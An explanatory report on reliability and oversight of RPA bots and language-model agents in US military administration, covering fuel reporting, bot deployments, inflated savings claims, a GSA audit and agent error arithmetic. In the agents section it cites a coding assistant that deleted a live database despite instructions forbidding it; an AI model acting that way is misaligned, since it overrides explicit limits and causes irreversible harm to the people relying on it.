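# Software bots and AI decision support in military administration and command: reliability and oversight

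## How automation enters military staff work

A military staff is the group of officers, soldiers and civilians who handle information for a commander. They collect reports, keep records of people, money and supplies, write plans, and present decisions to the person who must make them. Armed forces now use software throughout this work. Bots do clerical tasks such as copying figures between accounting and supply systems. Closer to the commander, decision-support systems sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans, offering information or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Most of the public evidence is American, because US auditors and officials publish the most. Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves are a separate subject, although *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares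 them with decision-support systems because both shape the human role in decisions to use force.

### What a staff does

*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) starts from NATO's definition of command and control, which covers the authority and duties of commanders and everything they do to direct forces and ensure their orders are carried out. The staff has no such authority of its own. Under *Staff Positions*, a chapter of an older US Army manual, a coordinating staff officer may only advise, plan and coordinate within one field, unless the commander grants more authority. In a battalion or brigade, these fields are numbered, with the S-1 handling personnel and the S-4 logistics.

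Each staff section keeps a "running estimate", a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the next one is feasible. Staffs often do this badly. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2*, written by people who coach and observe division staffs, reports that commanders frequently leave meetings without what they need because staffs brief only raw data, such as a combat-power percentage. In its example, if the facts are two, four and three, the commander needs to hear "nine", and the staff must be able to show how it added them up when asked.

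The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) divides planning into seven steps. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action (alternative plans), war-games them and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff turns it into orders. Commanders give guidance throughout, but they make the formal choice at the sixth step, after others have narrowed the options considerably. The procedure also needs many people. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) describes division staffs that struggle to fill their planning cells, which partly explains the appeal of software that can write drafts.

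### One request for fuel

A hypothetical tank company is on the second day of an exercise. Its vehicles hold 7,000 gallons of fuel when full. The platoon sergeants count what they have left, and the company's executive officer adds up the figures and gets 4,200 gallons. The executive officer then sends a short text over the vehicle network, reporting 60 percent on hand and requesting 2,800 gallons.

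The real version of this message is the logistics status report, or LOGSTAT. Barron (2025), an Army logistics trainer who has watched brigades get it wrong, writes about it in *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*. A platoon that runs out of time to count reports "No change" from the day before. Suppose one platoon in the invented company did that after burning 600 gallons in a day of driving. The company should then have requested 3,600 gallons, and its request is 600 short.

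The report goes to the battalion, where the S-4 should compare it with a forecast and telephone the company if the two disagree. Barron finds that many staffs just add up the reports and send them to the next level. The brigade does the same with its battalions' figures and sends a request to the division two or three days ahead of need. Errors grow as the figures move up. In Barron's example, battalions each request 5,000 gallons they have no room for, so the brigade requests more than 15,000 gallons, and four tanker trucks with eight soldiers make an unnecessary trip.

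Soldiers order spare parts and equipment through a more automated, web-based system called GCSS-Army. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, described it in *Defense Logistics* (2021). A soldier enters an order, the software assigns a priority, and the order waits until a commander approves it. Commanders can also see the state of their equipment on a dashboard that uses the same records. Soldiers told GAO that the system gave them a far better view of stocks. But it stopped working without a network connection, so units in the field wrote transactions down by hand and typed them in later.

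Both routes end with someone briefing the commander, usually using green, amber, red and black to represent percentages of stock. Belzer (2018) writes in *Assessment-based sustainment reporting* that this convention lets data "masquerade as knowledge", and that every officer has watched someone brief a shortage that later proved to be a mistake.

Software could help with the fuel request in several ways, each requiring a different kind of tool. It could copy the company's text message into the battalion's spreadsheet. It could compare the figure with a forecast and flag the platoon that supposedly drove all day without using fuel. It could write the paragraph for the briefing. It could also do the whole job, including querying the platoon, correcting the total and placing the order.

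### Four kinds of tool

A bot can do the copying. Robotic process automation (RPA) uses software programs, called bots, to carry out a fixed sequence of clerical steps in existing computer systems, as a person would at a keyboard. An attended bot runs while a person watches, and an unattended bot runs by itself on a schedule or trigger. The bot takes data from a record in a known format and enters it somewhere else. Soldiers interviewed by GAO complained that transferring equipment between units took 11 steps in the new system, compared with two in the old one, and that one wrong step blocked the order. Bots are suited to this kind of tedious work. Any clerk who can open both records can check the result. But if the platoon's figure of "4,200" is wrong, the bot will copy the mistake, and if a company starts reporting in litres, the bot won't work properly until someone rewrites its steps.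 Federal users of RPA thought bots different enough from ordinary software to write an *Internal Controls Addendum* on their particular risks and on audit readiness.

Flagging an unusual figure takes a model that classifies or predicts. Developers fit it to past data, and it returns a label, a score or a forecast, such as an estimate that a platoon has probably burned 600 gallons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, contrast this with older rule-based software. A formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and anyone can follow the arithmetic. It is often hard to reconstruct how a learned model reached its output. The S-4 can check a single flag with a telephone call, but to judge the model itself, a tester must compare a long run of forecasts with outcomes, and even that record can mislead.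 The US Air Force uses such a system to predict maintenance needs, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point to two weaknesses in the general approach. Data is often lost when an aircraft fails catastrophically, so a model learns least about the worst faults. A war of attrition may also make it sensible to give some machines only minimal maintenance, and peacetime records do not cover that policy.

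A language model, an AI system trained on text, would write the briefing paragraph from instructions and source documents. Checking it requires a reader with time to compare it against those documents, and fluent prose offers few signs of where to look. Wood and colleagues give the example of policy documents, where replacing a legal term with an everyday synonym can change what a soldier may lawfully do. They prefer GAMECHANGER, a DoD tool that mainly finds relevant policies and leaves the reading to people. They reject a German vendor's assurance that its document assistant cannot fabricate, arguing that these models produce likely text and have no tie to truth. That argument is too sweeping, since restricting a model to vetted documents does help, as they concede. But they are right that vetted inputs do not guarantee a faithful summary.

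An agent is a language model that chooses its own sequence of steps toward a goal, using tools it has been given. Told to "get this company refuelled", for example, it takes actions in other systems and may write a note describing them. The overseer needs more than the note to check its work, including a log of the actions and, for anything hard to undo, a chance to intervene beforehand. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a civilian case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

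Wood and colleagues argue that differences like these make it useless to judge "military AI" as a whole. In their examples from intelligence work, a face-recognition service may produce false matches and do worse on some ethnic groups, while a tool that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio traffic can mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Evidence against one is almost irrelevant to judging the other. They want researchers and officials to name the system and its task, and to avoid the word "AI" as far as possible.

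The argument is right about evidence but harder to apply to procurement, because products combine several kinds of system. GenAI.mil, the DoD portal for commercial language models, also lets staff build agents, and Wood and colleagues themselves describe a Palantir intelligence platform that combines image recognition, text analysis, rule-based alerts and a query interface. A buyer gets all of these functions under one name, so it makes sense to judge each function separately, by what it does to a particular piece of staff work.

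### Before the language models

Militaries tried to improve decisions through calculation before any of these tools existed. In the 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara brought in systems analysis, which compared military programmes by cost and effect, and the Vietnam War showed its limits. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how units inflated the body count, the number of enemy dead used to measure progress, to please their superiors. In a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2 percent of American commanders thought it an effective measure. A better model would have processed the inflated figures just as readily. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. Wood and colleagues describe the early ones as intricate decision trees, to which designers gradually added more expert knowledge by hand. Air-defence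 crews came to use automated systems to help detect objects in the sky. With machine learning, developers later began to fit models to large volumes of data instead of writing every rule, and language models added drafting and summarising.

### Informing, recommending and executing

The kind of tool and what the staff lets it do are separate questions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For staff work, three categories are enough. Software informs when it reports that the company has 60 percent of its fuel, recommends when it proposes sending two tankers tonight, and executes when it places the order. Even a simple bot executes, within its fixed steps, while a very sophisticated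 model may only inform. GCSS-Army's pending status shows the line between recommending and executing, because the order is complete but nothing moves until a commander approves it.

The line between informing and recommending is much less firm. Barron notes that units have tended to report amber as soon as stocks fall below 90 percent, and red at 70. By that convention the invented company is red. If red triggers an emergency resupply, whoever set the threshold has in effect already recommended a convoy, and the commander sees only a colour. Barron would reset the bands so that units use more of their stock before they request resupply, which means the same fuel level might lead to a different decision.

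Software that ranks or nominates options can largely determine a decision that a person formally makes, much as staff officers can. Staff officers have no authority to decide, but their conclusions and recommendations "drive a commander's decisions", according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned. If they draft three courses of action, a commander who picks one of the three may never consider a fourth. Psychologists have long known that the wording and presentation of options affect which one people choose, and Wood and colleagues apply that finding to such software. People may also rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency called automation bias.

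A commander can ask a captain to show the working behind an estimate, and can learn over months which captains to doubt, but a machine-learning model's working may not be available in a form that anyone can follow. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the tool strengthens human judgement, when in some uses it appears to weaken it. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out decades ago that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an S-4 who once built the fuel forecast now reviews one produced by software, and may slowly lose the feel for consumption needed to review it well.

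### Reliability and oversight

A tool's reliability is how often it is right under given conditions. An accuracy figure means little without those conditions. A tool that reads 98 of 100 typed supply forms correctly may do far worse on the hurried radio messages a battalion receives in the field.

For agents, Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from average accuracy. They borrow four properties from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. The first is consistency, meaning that repeated runs of the same task give the same result. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, they score the task as (2p − 1)² and average over all tasks. Two agents that each succeed 80 percent of the time on ten types of supply request can therefore score differently. An agent that always handles eight types correctly and always fails on the other two scores 1, while one that succeeds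 in 80 percent of runs on every type scores 0.36. Staff can give the first agent the eight types it handles and leave the other two to a clerk, but they have to check everything the second agent does.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its accuracy in normal conditions. An agent that falls from 90 to 72 percent when someone renames the columns of a spreadsheet scores 0.8. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that a user knows when to step in. Safety, in the researchers' narrow sense, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm follows. They leave it out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a disaster on the hundredth would still have a high average. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of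 releases, while accuracy had risen noticeably more. A staff that replaces its model with a more capable one therefore has to test reliability again.

Oversight concerns who can notice an error, who can stop it before it takes effect, and who answers for it afterwards. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an overseer: the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The battalion S-4, for example, needs a forecast to compare with the company's 4,200 gallons and the power to hold the report back. Self-control fails when the officer has been awake for two days, and intentions fail in a unit that, as Barron complains, prefers a punctual report with bad data to a correct one that is slightly late. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot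 supply good intentions but can encourage them by making the job satisfying.

Army practice, unlike the four conditions, establishes who is responsible for the error, at least when people do the work. Barron writes that company commanders may have someone else compile the fuel report but remain responsible if it is late or wrong. The same rule extends easily to a bot or an agent, so that an officer is always formally responsible. But the rule works only if that officer also had the knowledge and the power to catch the mistake, and an officer who signs for 200 automated orders an hour has neither.

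## Software bots in military administration

US defence agencies have run bots since at least 2018, mainly in accounting, billing and supply records. A bot works much faster than a clerk, so even one that is usually right can repeat a mistake many times and do a lot of damage before anyone checks its work.

### One bot, step by step

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys and stores supplies for the US forces, uses bots to route referrals, notify suppliers and retrieve proof of delivery (Skelton, 2026, *Bot boost*). Similar routine work at a hypothetical supply agency might be filing 10,000 delivery receipts a night, each under the account of the depot that took delivery.

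A scheduler starts the bot at 11 p.m. Other bots wait for a trigger such as an incoming email or a clerk's click. The bot fetches a user name and password from an encrypted store, enters them on the records system's log-in page and opens the first receipt. If the receipt is a file with a fixed layout, the bot takes the order number from a known column. If an older system has no such file, the bot reads the screen, either by finding the box labelled "order number" or by looking where that box normally appears.

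The bot then applies a rule to find the account. In this agency, the first three characters of an order number identify a depot, and a table matches each depot with an account. The bot types the account into the record, saves it and opens the next receipt. If a receipt doesn't fit the rule, perhaps because someone left the order number blank, a clerk might ring the depot, but the bot can only put the receipt in an exception queue for a person to deal with in the morning, and carry on. For every receipt, it logs the time, the login it used, what it read and what it entered.

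The Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network of staff from more than 50 federal agencies, published advice on controlling software bots in *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020). It argues that bots are in one sense safer than people, because they can do only what they are programmed to do, and that the danger comes from how much data they can access and how many transactions they process.

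### Why an unattended bot needs its own identity

A clerk could run the same steps with an attended bot by logging in, starting the bot and watching it work. The General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, has different log-in rules for attended and unattended bots. Under its *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023), an attended bot uses the stored credentials of the person running it, while an unattended bot gets a separate account, known as a non-person entity. Vault software changes the account's password frequently, and the account should have only the permissions the task needs.

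If the supply agency skipped this and ran its nightly bot under a clerk's account, its records would show the clerk filing 10,000 receipts in the middle of the night, and an investigator could not easily separate the clerk's own entries from the bot's. The bot would also have every permission the clerk had built up, whether or not it needed them. When the clerk left, the agency would have to stop the bot or keep the clerk's account active.

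GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021, last revised April 2025) cites a White House requirement that the identities of automated tools be "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". It assigns each tool a sponsor, who must be a federal employee and is responsible for the tool's compliance, and a custodian, who looks after it day to day.

The playbook also scores risk on six factors. The receipts bot would get 10 points for running unattended, 5 for using ordinary operational data, 5 for reaching only the internal network, 5 for affecting routine business, 10 for using a standard account and 10 for acting without prior review. Its total would be 45, a "moderate" risk. An attended version whose results a clerk reviewed first would score 30, a "low" risk. Agencies may decide that low-risk tools need no identity of their own. If the receipts contained social security numbers,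 the unattended bot would score 95, a "critical" risk, and its sponsor and custodian would have to reconfirm their responsibility every six months.

The scoring is poorly suited to clerical work. Personal data adds 50 points to this bot's score, and running unattended adds only 10. The playbook does give 90 points for access to "very high volumes" of operational data. Someone has to decide whether 10,000 receipts a night qualifies, which would move the bot from moderate to critical. But no factor counts how many records a bot changes, which largely determines how much repair a mistake requires.

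Military systems were slow to accommodate bots as users. Nextgov's *Defense is Embracing Robotic Process Automation But It's Not Yet Scaling It* reported that in 2020 Eric Hansen, a retired Army intelligence officer then working for the bot vendor Blue Prism, described account forms that could not be submitted until someone selected "male" or "female" for the bot. A DoD instruction issued in May 2023 sets procedures for authenticating both "person and non-person entities", according to Inside Defense's *DOD instruction on identity authentication for info systems* (2023).

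### What the military has deployed

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs DoD networks, tried a bot in 2018 to help prepare for a financial audit. Staff doubted that it could match their accuracy, so managers tested it against one of their most capable employees at pulling supporting documents. In 15 minutes, the bot pulled 150 items and the employee pulled two. DISA reported that this ended nearly all the doubts, although the result it published was a count and did not measure accuracy. The pilot lasted 12 weeks, cost about $250,000 and covered four tasks, mostly moving documents into shared folders. The bot worked under credentials derived from a human employee's. In its financial report for fiscal 2025, DISA says it is expanding its use of robotic process automation (RPA).

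The Defense Logistics Agency's *Software bot adoption adds efficiencies to DLA processes* (2021) reports that the agency had put bots into 109 processes by February 2021, and that 86 of those processes needed no human interaction. One bot works on bills for the more than 53,000 printers, scanners and similar devices that DLA manages. A funding or contract error can stop a monthly bill from going out, and staff used to create a sales order by hand for each missing bill. Between December 2020 and February 2021, the team used the bot to bill more than $1.5 million. DLA was already owed this money, so the figure measures how much work went through the bot, and the saving is in staff time.

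The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays DoD's people and suppliers, began with 12 attended bots. One produces hundreds of reports in each reporting cycle and saves them to a shared drive. More than 30 accountants generated over 36,000 such reports in fiscal 2020. Another bot checks travellers' bank details before the service pays their claims. By mid-2021, it had checked more than 130,000 claims and updated some 48,000 records, as Lawson (2021) reports in *Robotics Team recognized with award*. The service expected the 12 bots to save nearly 10,000 hours and almost $466,000. That is about $47 an hour, so the dollar figure may simply be the hours multiplied by a labour rate.

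By November 2022, DoD had more than 600 bots, over half of them in financial management, and the Navy had deployed nearly 200. In Defense One's *The Pentagon Failed Its Audit Again, But Says Bots Could Change That*, the department's finance chief, Mike McCord, said that bots let the Army pull 96 percent of its audit samples in one day, a job that could take a person up to ten days. He added that this speed had not yet changed any audit opinion.

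The Navy has deployed more than 500 bots and "repurposed" over two million hours of staff time, according to a Navy finance official interviewed in FedScoop's 2026 *Navy’s Ashley Elizabeth Evans on maximizing automation value*. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances, counted 17,200 hours saved across 28 automations in March 2025, a few of which may use machine learning as well as fixed rules. DCSA (2025) says one automation, which loads the data behind its monthly vetting bills, raised the loading rate from 1,300 people an hour to 30,000. Skelton reports that DLA's weapons-support branch credits its bots with completing 75,000 records and saving about 18,000 hours, or about 14 minutes a record.

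Some bots notify people without changing records. *NSWC Panama City civilians develop first comptroller robotic process automation* (Burch, 2025) describes a payroll bot at a Navy research centre in Florida that looks for missing or unapproved working time and notifies the people concerned. If it raises a false alarm, someone reads an unnecessary message, but payroll does not change.

### How far to believe the savings

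All of these savings are the agencies' own estimates, and some are hard to interpret. In 2021 a U.S. Navy supply bot was consolidating notes on 2,424 backlogged item records at about 35 seconds per transaction. At one transaction per record, the backlog would take about 24 hours. The Navy projected a saving of roughly 2,500 hours, so it was either counting a good deal of later work or assuming that a person would need about an hour for each record.

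The Department of Defense's *Financial Improvement and Audit Remediation Report* (2025) says Navy bots "helped prevent" $18.5 billion in abnormal accounts payable and $1.5 billion in unsupported accounting entries in fiscal 2024. These are amounts in the books that would have needed correction or explanation, not cash savings. The word "helped" does not specify how much of the work staff did.

Auditors have found similar claims at civilian agencies to be overstated. The US housing department reported that 14 bots were saving 13,644 hours a year. Its inspector general, an internal but independent auditor, found seven distinct bots saving 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023).

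The tax agency's case is more instructive because the bot worked but staff often didn't use it. It collected data from several websites to check whether a contractor was fit to receive a contract, and the agency expected it to save 11,250 hours a year. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020) put the first year's saving at 2,740 hours. Contracting staff had used the bot on 1,096 new contracts and possibly done the check by hand on another 1,618, because managers had preferred not to make the bot compulsory. The projection was also too high. At the agency's figure of 2.5 hours per check, using the bot on all 2,774 new contracts would have saved 6,935 hours. The 2.5 hours was itself an estimate, and the auditors did not test whether the bot's checks were accurate.

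Dividing the claimed hours by the number of bots gives a rough comparison.

| Program | Bots | Hours | Hours per bot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Finance and Accounting Service, expected | 12 | nearly 10,000 | about 830 | Lawson |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, claimed | 28 | 17,200 | about 610 | DCSA |
| DLA weapons support, claimed | 20 uses | 18,000 | about 900 | Skelton |
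| Navy, claimed | over 500 | over 2 million | about 4,000 | FedScoop |
| Housing department, claimed (civilian) | 14 | 13,644 | about 970 | Federal Times |
| Housing department, audited (civilian) | 7 | 1,015 | 145 | Federal Times |

The periods differ, and the Navy's total may cover several years. But 4,000 hours per bot, counting the trivial ones, is about two years of full-time work, and the Navy would need good records to support that figure. The smaller military claims look much like the housing department's before the audit. They could be right, but someone should ask the users how long the work took before the bots.

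### How bots fail, and what catches the failure

Bots depend on screens that other people control. If the vendor of the records system adds a "priority" box above the order number, a bot that searches for the label will still find the order number, but one that goes by position will read "02" instead. If "02" matches no depot, all 10,000 receipts will go to the exception queue, where the clerk is certain to notice them. It is worse if the bot picks up something plausible, such as the number of an earlier order, and files the receipt under that.

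The federal guide recommends a written agreement under which system owners warn the bot office of upcoming changes. The office can then update the bot, test it in a copy of the system and release it on the same day as the new screen. The guide also advises small bot programs not to spend much on maintenance, since bots "should, by their nature, seldom break". That may be true of the bot's own code, but a change to the screen can still break the bot.

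A wrong rule is harder to spot. For example, when a new depot opens, whoever updates the table might enter a neighbouring depot's account by mistake. If the new depot accounts for 0.5 percent of receipts, the bot would misfile 50 a night. It would raise no exceptions, because it would find a match for each receipt. Accountants who reconcile the books every 30 days would then find 1,500 errors. A clerk filing 200 receipts a day from the same table would have made about 30, and might have wondered why the new depot never seemed to receive anything. The new depot's account would be missing 1,500 deliveries, and someone may order the goods again. However, because the errors share a cause, a single query can find them all.

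For errors at this scale, the guide recommends monitoring, error logs and fail-safes in the bot's code. If a clerk examines 100 random receipts each morning and recognises any that are misfiled, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. On average the clerk would find the fault on the second or third morning, after the bot had misfiled about 130 receipts. A fail-safe could do better by comparing each depot's total with the number of deliveries it reported and stopping the bot if the two differed. The guide also recommends that the person who did the job by hand, who is the most likely to know about a new depot, approve the bot's test results. It warns that after a bot has run for years, there may be nobody left who understands the whole process, and advises agencies to document it at the start.

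Exceptions pile up when nobody has time to review them. If 2 percent of receipts go to the queue, that is 200 a night, and a clerk who can clear 120 will be 2,400 behind after 30 nights. By then there is a strong temptation to loosen the rule so that fewer receipts go to the queue. The guide recommends deciding in advance how much error is tolerable and naming who investigates a failure, who must hear about it and which developer fixes it. For large payments, it recommends stopping the bot until an analyst approves the transaction, and accepts that this makes the process less efficient. The approval step also works only if the analyst has time to look at the transaction, and the officer who signs for 200 orders an hour has the same problem.

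Excess access rights make a bot's other failures worse. The receipts bot only needs to read receipts and write to one field, but if an administrator sets it up by copying a clerk's profile, it may also be able to delete records or open personnel files. A faulty rule can do more damage when the bot has more access, though security staff usually think of excess rights as an opening for thieves. The guide tells agencies to manage separate credentials for unattended bots and keep a log of who holds access. For GSA's more complex bots, the agency's 2023 policy also requires a reviewer to use a video of the bot at work and an extract of its workflow to correct its permissions to what the task needs.

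The last failure concerns duties that an organisation has deliberately split between two people. In a payments office one person enters an invoice and another approves it, so a false invoice gets through only if both are careless or dishonest. If one bot does both jobs, the records still show an entry and an approval, but nobody has made a second judgement. Using two bots doesn't help much if both read the same faulty table.

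The guide's advice on separating duties mostly covers the people who build, test and run the bot. One person should build it, a tester should help test it, and an administrator who cannot alter the code should run it. For the bot's own work, the nearest control in the guide is the human approval described above. An agency also has to make sure that no bot account can both enter and approve. GSA's policy lets several bots share an account if they need the same permissions, which reduces administrative work but makes it harder to trace which bot did what. The guide recommends giving every bot a unique name for this reason.

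DLA's weapons-support branch presents another challenge to this separation, because its bots are built by "citizen developers", procurement and supply staff who learn to build, test and maintain bots themselves. This approach has considerable advantages. The staff know the work, and Skelton reports that mapping a process sometimes leads them to fix it before they automate anything. They also follow coding standards and keep test plans. But the guide warns that one person can become a bot's developer, tester and operator within days, and Skelton doesn't make clear whether DLA keeps those roles apart.

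The guide's weak point is how it phases in these controls. It sorts programs into four levels by the number of bots and the hours of work they save, and recommends more controls at each level. It recommends separate development and operating environments at five bots, and tamper-proof central logs at 20. A program with three bots is at the lowest level even if one of them files 10,000 receipts a night. The guide says controls should match the actual risk, which an agency could judge better by the number of transactions and the amount of money they move.

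### The audit of GSA's bots

GSA set up the network that wrote the guide, so it should be more likely than most agencies to follow such advice with its own bots. Its Office of Inspector General published an audit, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program*, in August 2024. GSA is a civilian agency, but its bots copy data, fill in forms and send emails much as military bots do. It had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones in December 2022.

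The auditors found that GSA was doing none of the three kinds of monitoring its policy required. GSA was supposed to set a baseline of normal bot behaviour and alert managers if a bot read or moved more data than it should, but it never developed the ability to do this. Custodians were supposed to review the bots' logs every week, but nobody had given them access. The program also did not carry out the required annual review of each bot.

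Program managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. Weekly log reviews for more than a hundred bots may well be. But GSA dropped all three requirements from the policy in February 2023, during the audit, without first working out what should replace them. The revised policy still has a heading for an annual review, but the yearly duty under it is mainly to update privacy paperwork. The policy also calls for developers to record an unattended bot's expected running time and file activity "where possible and practical", but includes no routine for comparing that record with what the bot does.

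The auditors then sampled 20 active bots and examined the security plans of the 16 systems those bots used. None of the 16 plans described the bots' access as the policy required. Seven did not mention bots, and ten failed to list and authorise the non-person accounts. When the auditors raised this, GSA changed the requirement to "suggested actions", but it later agreed to restore the requirement.

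The access failures were worst for retired bots. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to its 24 retired bots, and it failed to remove access for 55 of them within the 14-day limit the auditors used. Seven custodians kept access for almost ten months to a bot that had handled personal data such as social security numbers. Eight still had access to a retired bot when the auditors checked. GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers. The program's director said that when GSA set up the program, nobody had considered how to retire a bot.

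GSA accepted all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It argued that the 14-day rule covers only notifying account managers, and that disabling a retired bot reduces the risk from leftover access. It also said its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed, because a bot could delete or overwrite data only if someone had programmed it to. This is a fair answer to concerns about a bot acting outside its programming, but it doesn't address the problem log reviews are meant to catch, where a bot follows a bad rule exactly as written.

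The audit examined compliance and reports no case in which a GSA bot damaged records or leaked data. Its sample of systems was too selective to support a rate for the whole agency. Because log reviews were missing, the absence of known damage is only limited evidence that none occurred. In April 2026, the GSA Office of Inspector General still listed four of the seven recommendations as open, including one to reassess how GSA monitors its bots.

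GSA responded better to an earlier audit of its savings. In 2023 the inspector general found no reliable support for GSA's claim that bots freed more than 240,000 hours a year, because GSA had not checked the hours with the people who used the bots. The audit recommended that GSA measure the hours properly and track what each bot costs. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded that the agency had taken appropriate action on both recommendations.

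No equivalent public audit of a military bot program was found, though one may exist. The Department of Defense's 2025 report lists access controls and segregation of duties among its department-wide weaknesses, but that finding covers its financial systems in general, not bots specifically. Some military bots do the job that GSA neglected. Lawson describes one at the Defense Finance and Accounting Service that removes departing employees' access to a document system within 24 hours, a task that could previously take two weeks. An auditor would have to check whether anyone removes the bots' own access as promptly.

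## Language-model agents in staff work

Language-model agents choose their own steps, so they can take on clerical work that is too irregular for bots, but their mistakes are harder to find. When a delivery receipt has no order number, for example, a bot can only leave it for a clerk, while an agent can try to work out where it belongs.

### How an agent files a receipt

Suppose the hypothetical supply agency replaces its receipts bot with an agent. An employee instructs it in writing to file each receipt under the account of the depot that took delivery, and to ask if it can't tell which depot that was. The software running the agent sends the language model this instruction, the receipt and a list of tools, which are actions the agent may take, such as searching the order records, opening a supplier's shipping notice or entering an account.

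The model uses the records system only by writing requests to use tools, such as a search for one supplier's orders in March. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. For a receipt with no order number, the agent might identify the supplier, find its recent orders, match one of them by date and quantity, look up the depot's account and enter it in the record. It may then reopen the record to check that the account is there, and finish with a note that it matched the receipt to an order of 200 filters for Depot 14.

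If the supplier sent 200 filters to two depots that week, the agent may pick the wrong one and write a note that looks as convincing as a correct one. The next night it may misread a smudged date or take a supplier's billing address for the delivery address. No single query will find the agent's mistakes, whereas one could find every error caused by a wrong entry in the bot's table. A clerk who reruns the same receipt to investigate may also get a different answer. Agents can repeat an error too, for example if the instruction is ambiguous.

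Agents cope better with change than bots do. A new box on the screen that would send all 10,000 of the bot's receipts to the exception queue might not affect an agent at all. But those exceptions also warned the clerk that something had changed, and an agent that kept working might not give that warning.

### Five steps at 98 percent

Filing that receipt took five steps before the final check. If the agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). On 10,000 receipts a night, it would misfile about 960. With the same accuracy per step, it would get a 20-step job right only 67 percent of the time. If the errors were not independent, the agent would still file at least 90 percent of receipts correctly in the five-step job. That share could reach 98 percent if the same illegible receipts caused trouble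 at every step, because the errors would fall on fewer receipts.

Checking the agent's work after each step can prevent most of these failures. If the check catches nine errors in ten and the agent then gets the step right, the error rate per step falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance of completing five steps without an error rises from about 90 percent (0.98⁵) to about 99 percent (0.998⁵).

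| Check | Receipts filed correctly | Misfiled per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 961 |
| After each step, catching half the errors | 95.1% | 490 |
| After each step, catching nine in ten | 99.0% | 100 |
| At the end only, catching half the errors | 95.2% | 480 |
| At the end only, catching nine in ten | 99.0% | 96 |

By this arithmetic, one check at the end would do as well as five along the way if it caught the same share of errors, but it usually catches a smaller share. A reviewer who reads only the finished note about Depot 14 has no reason to think of another depot, while one who reads the search results can see two orders for 200 filters. A check at the end also comes after the agent has changed the record.

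A check is much less useful if it tends to miss the same things as the agent. A model reviewing its own match may misread a smudged date again, whereas a fixed rule that compares quantities doesn't use the model. DoD staff can now choose among three companies' models, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests using them for "a first, second and third opinion". This may help catch errors peculiar to one model, but if the shipping notice itself is wrong, all three may return the same wrong depot.

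People can't do all of this checking. Five checks on each of 10,000 receipts make 50,000 checks a night. If only 1 percent of those raise a false alarm, a clerk who can clear 120 alarms would face 500. The agency would have to automate most of the checks and have the clerk review only doubtful matches before the agent changes the record.

### The spread of GenAI.mil

DoD launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that staff learned of it from a pop-up on their computers, which some suspected was a cybersecurity test. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the time. Two months later, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, published by the Department of War (a name DoD has also used since 2025), announced more than a million users.

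James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil by September 2026, and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). In June, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, had given a much higher figure for daily use, saying that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so officials were probably working from different dates or definitions.

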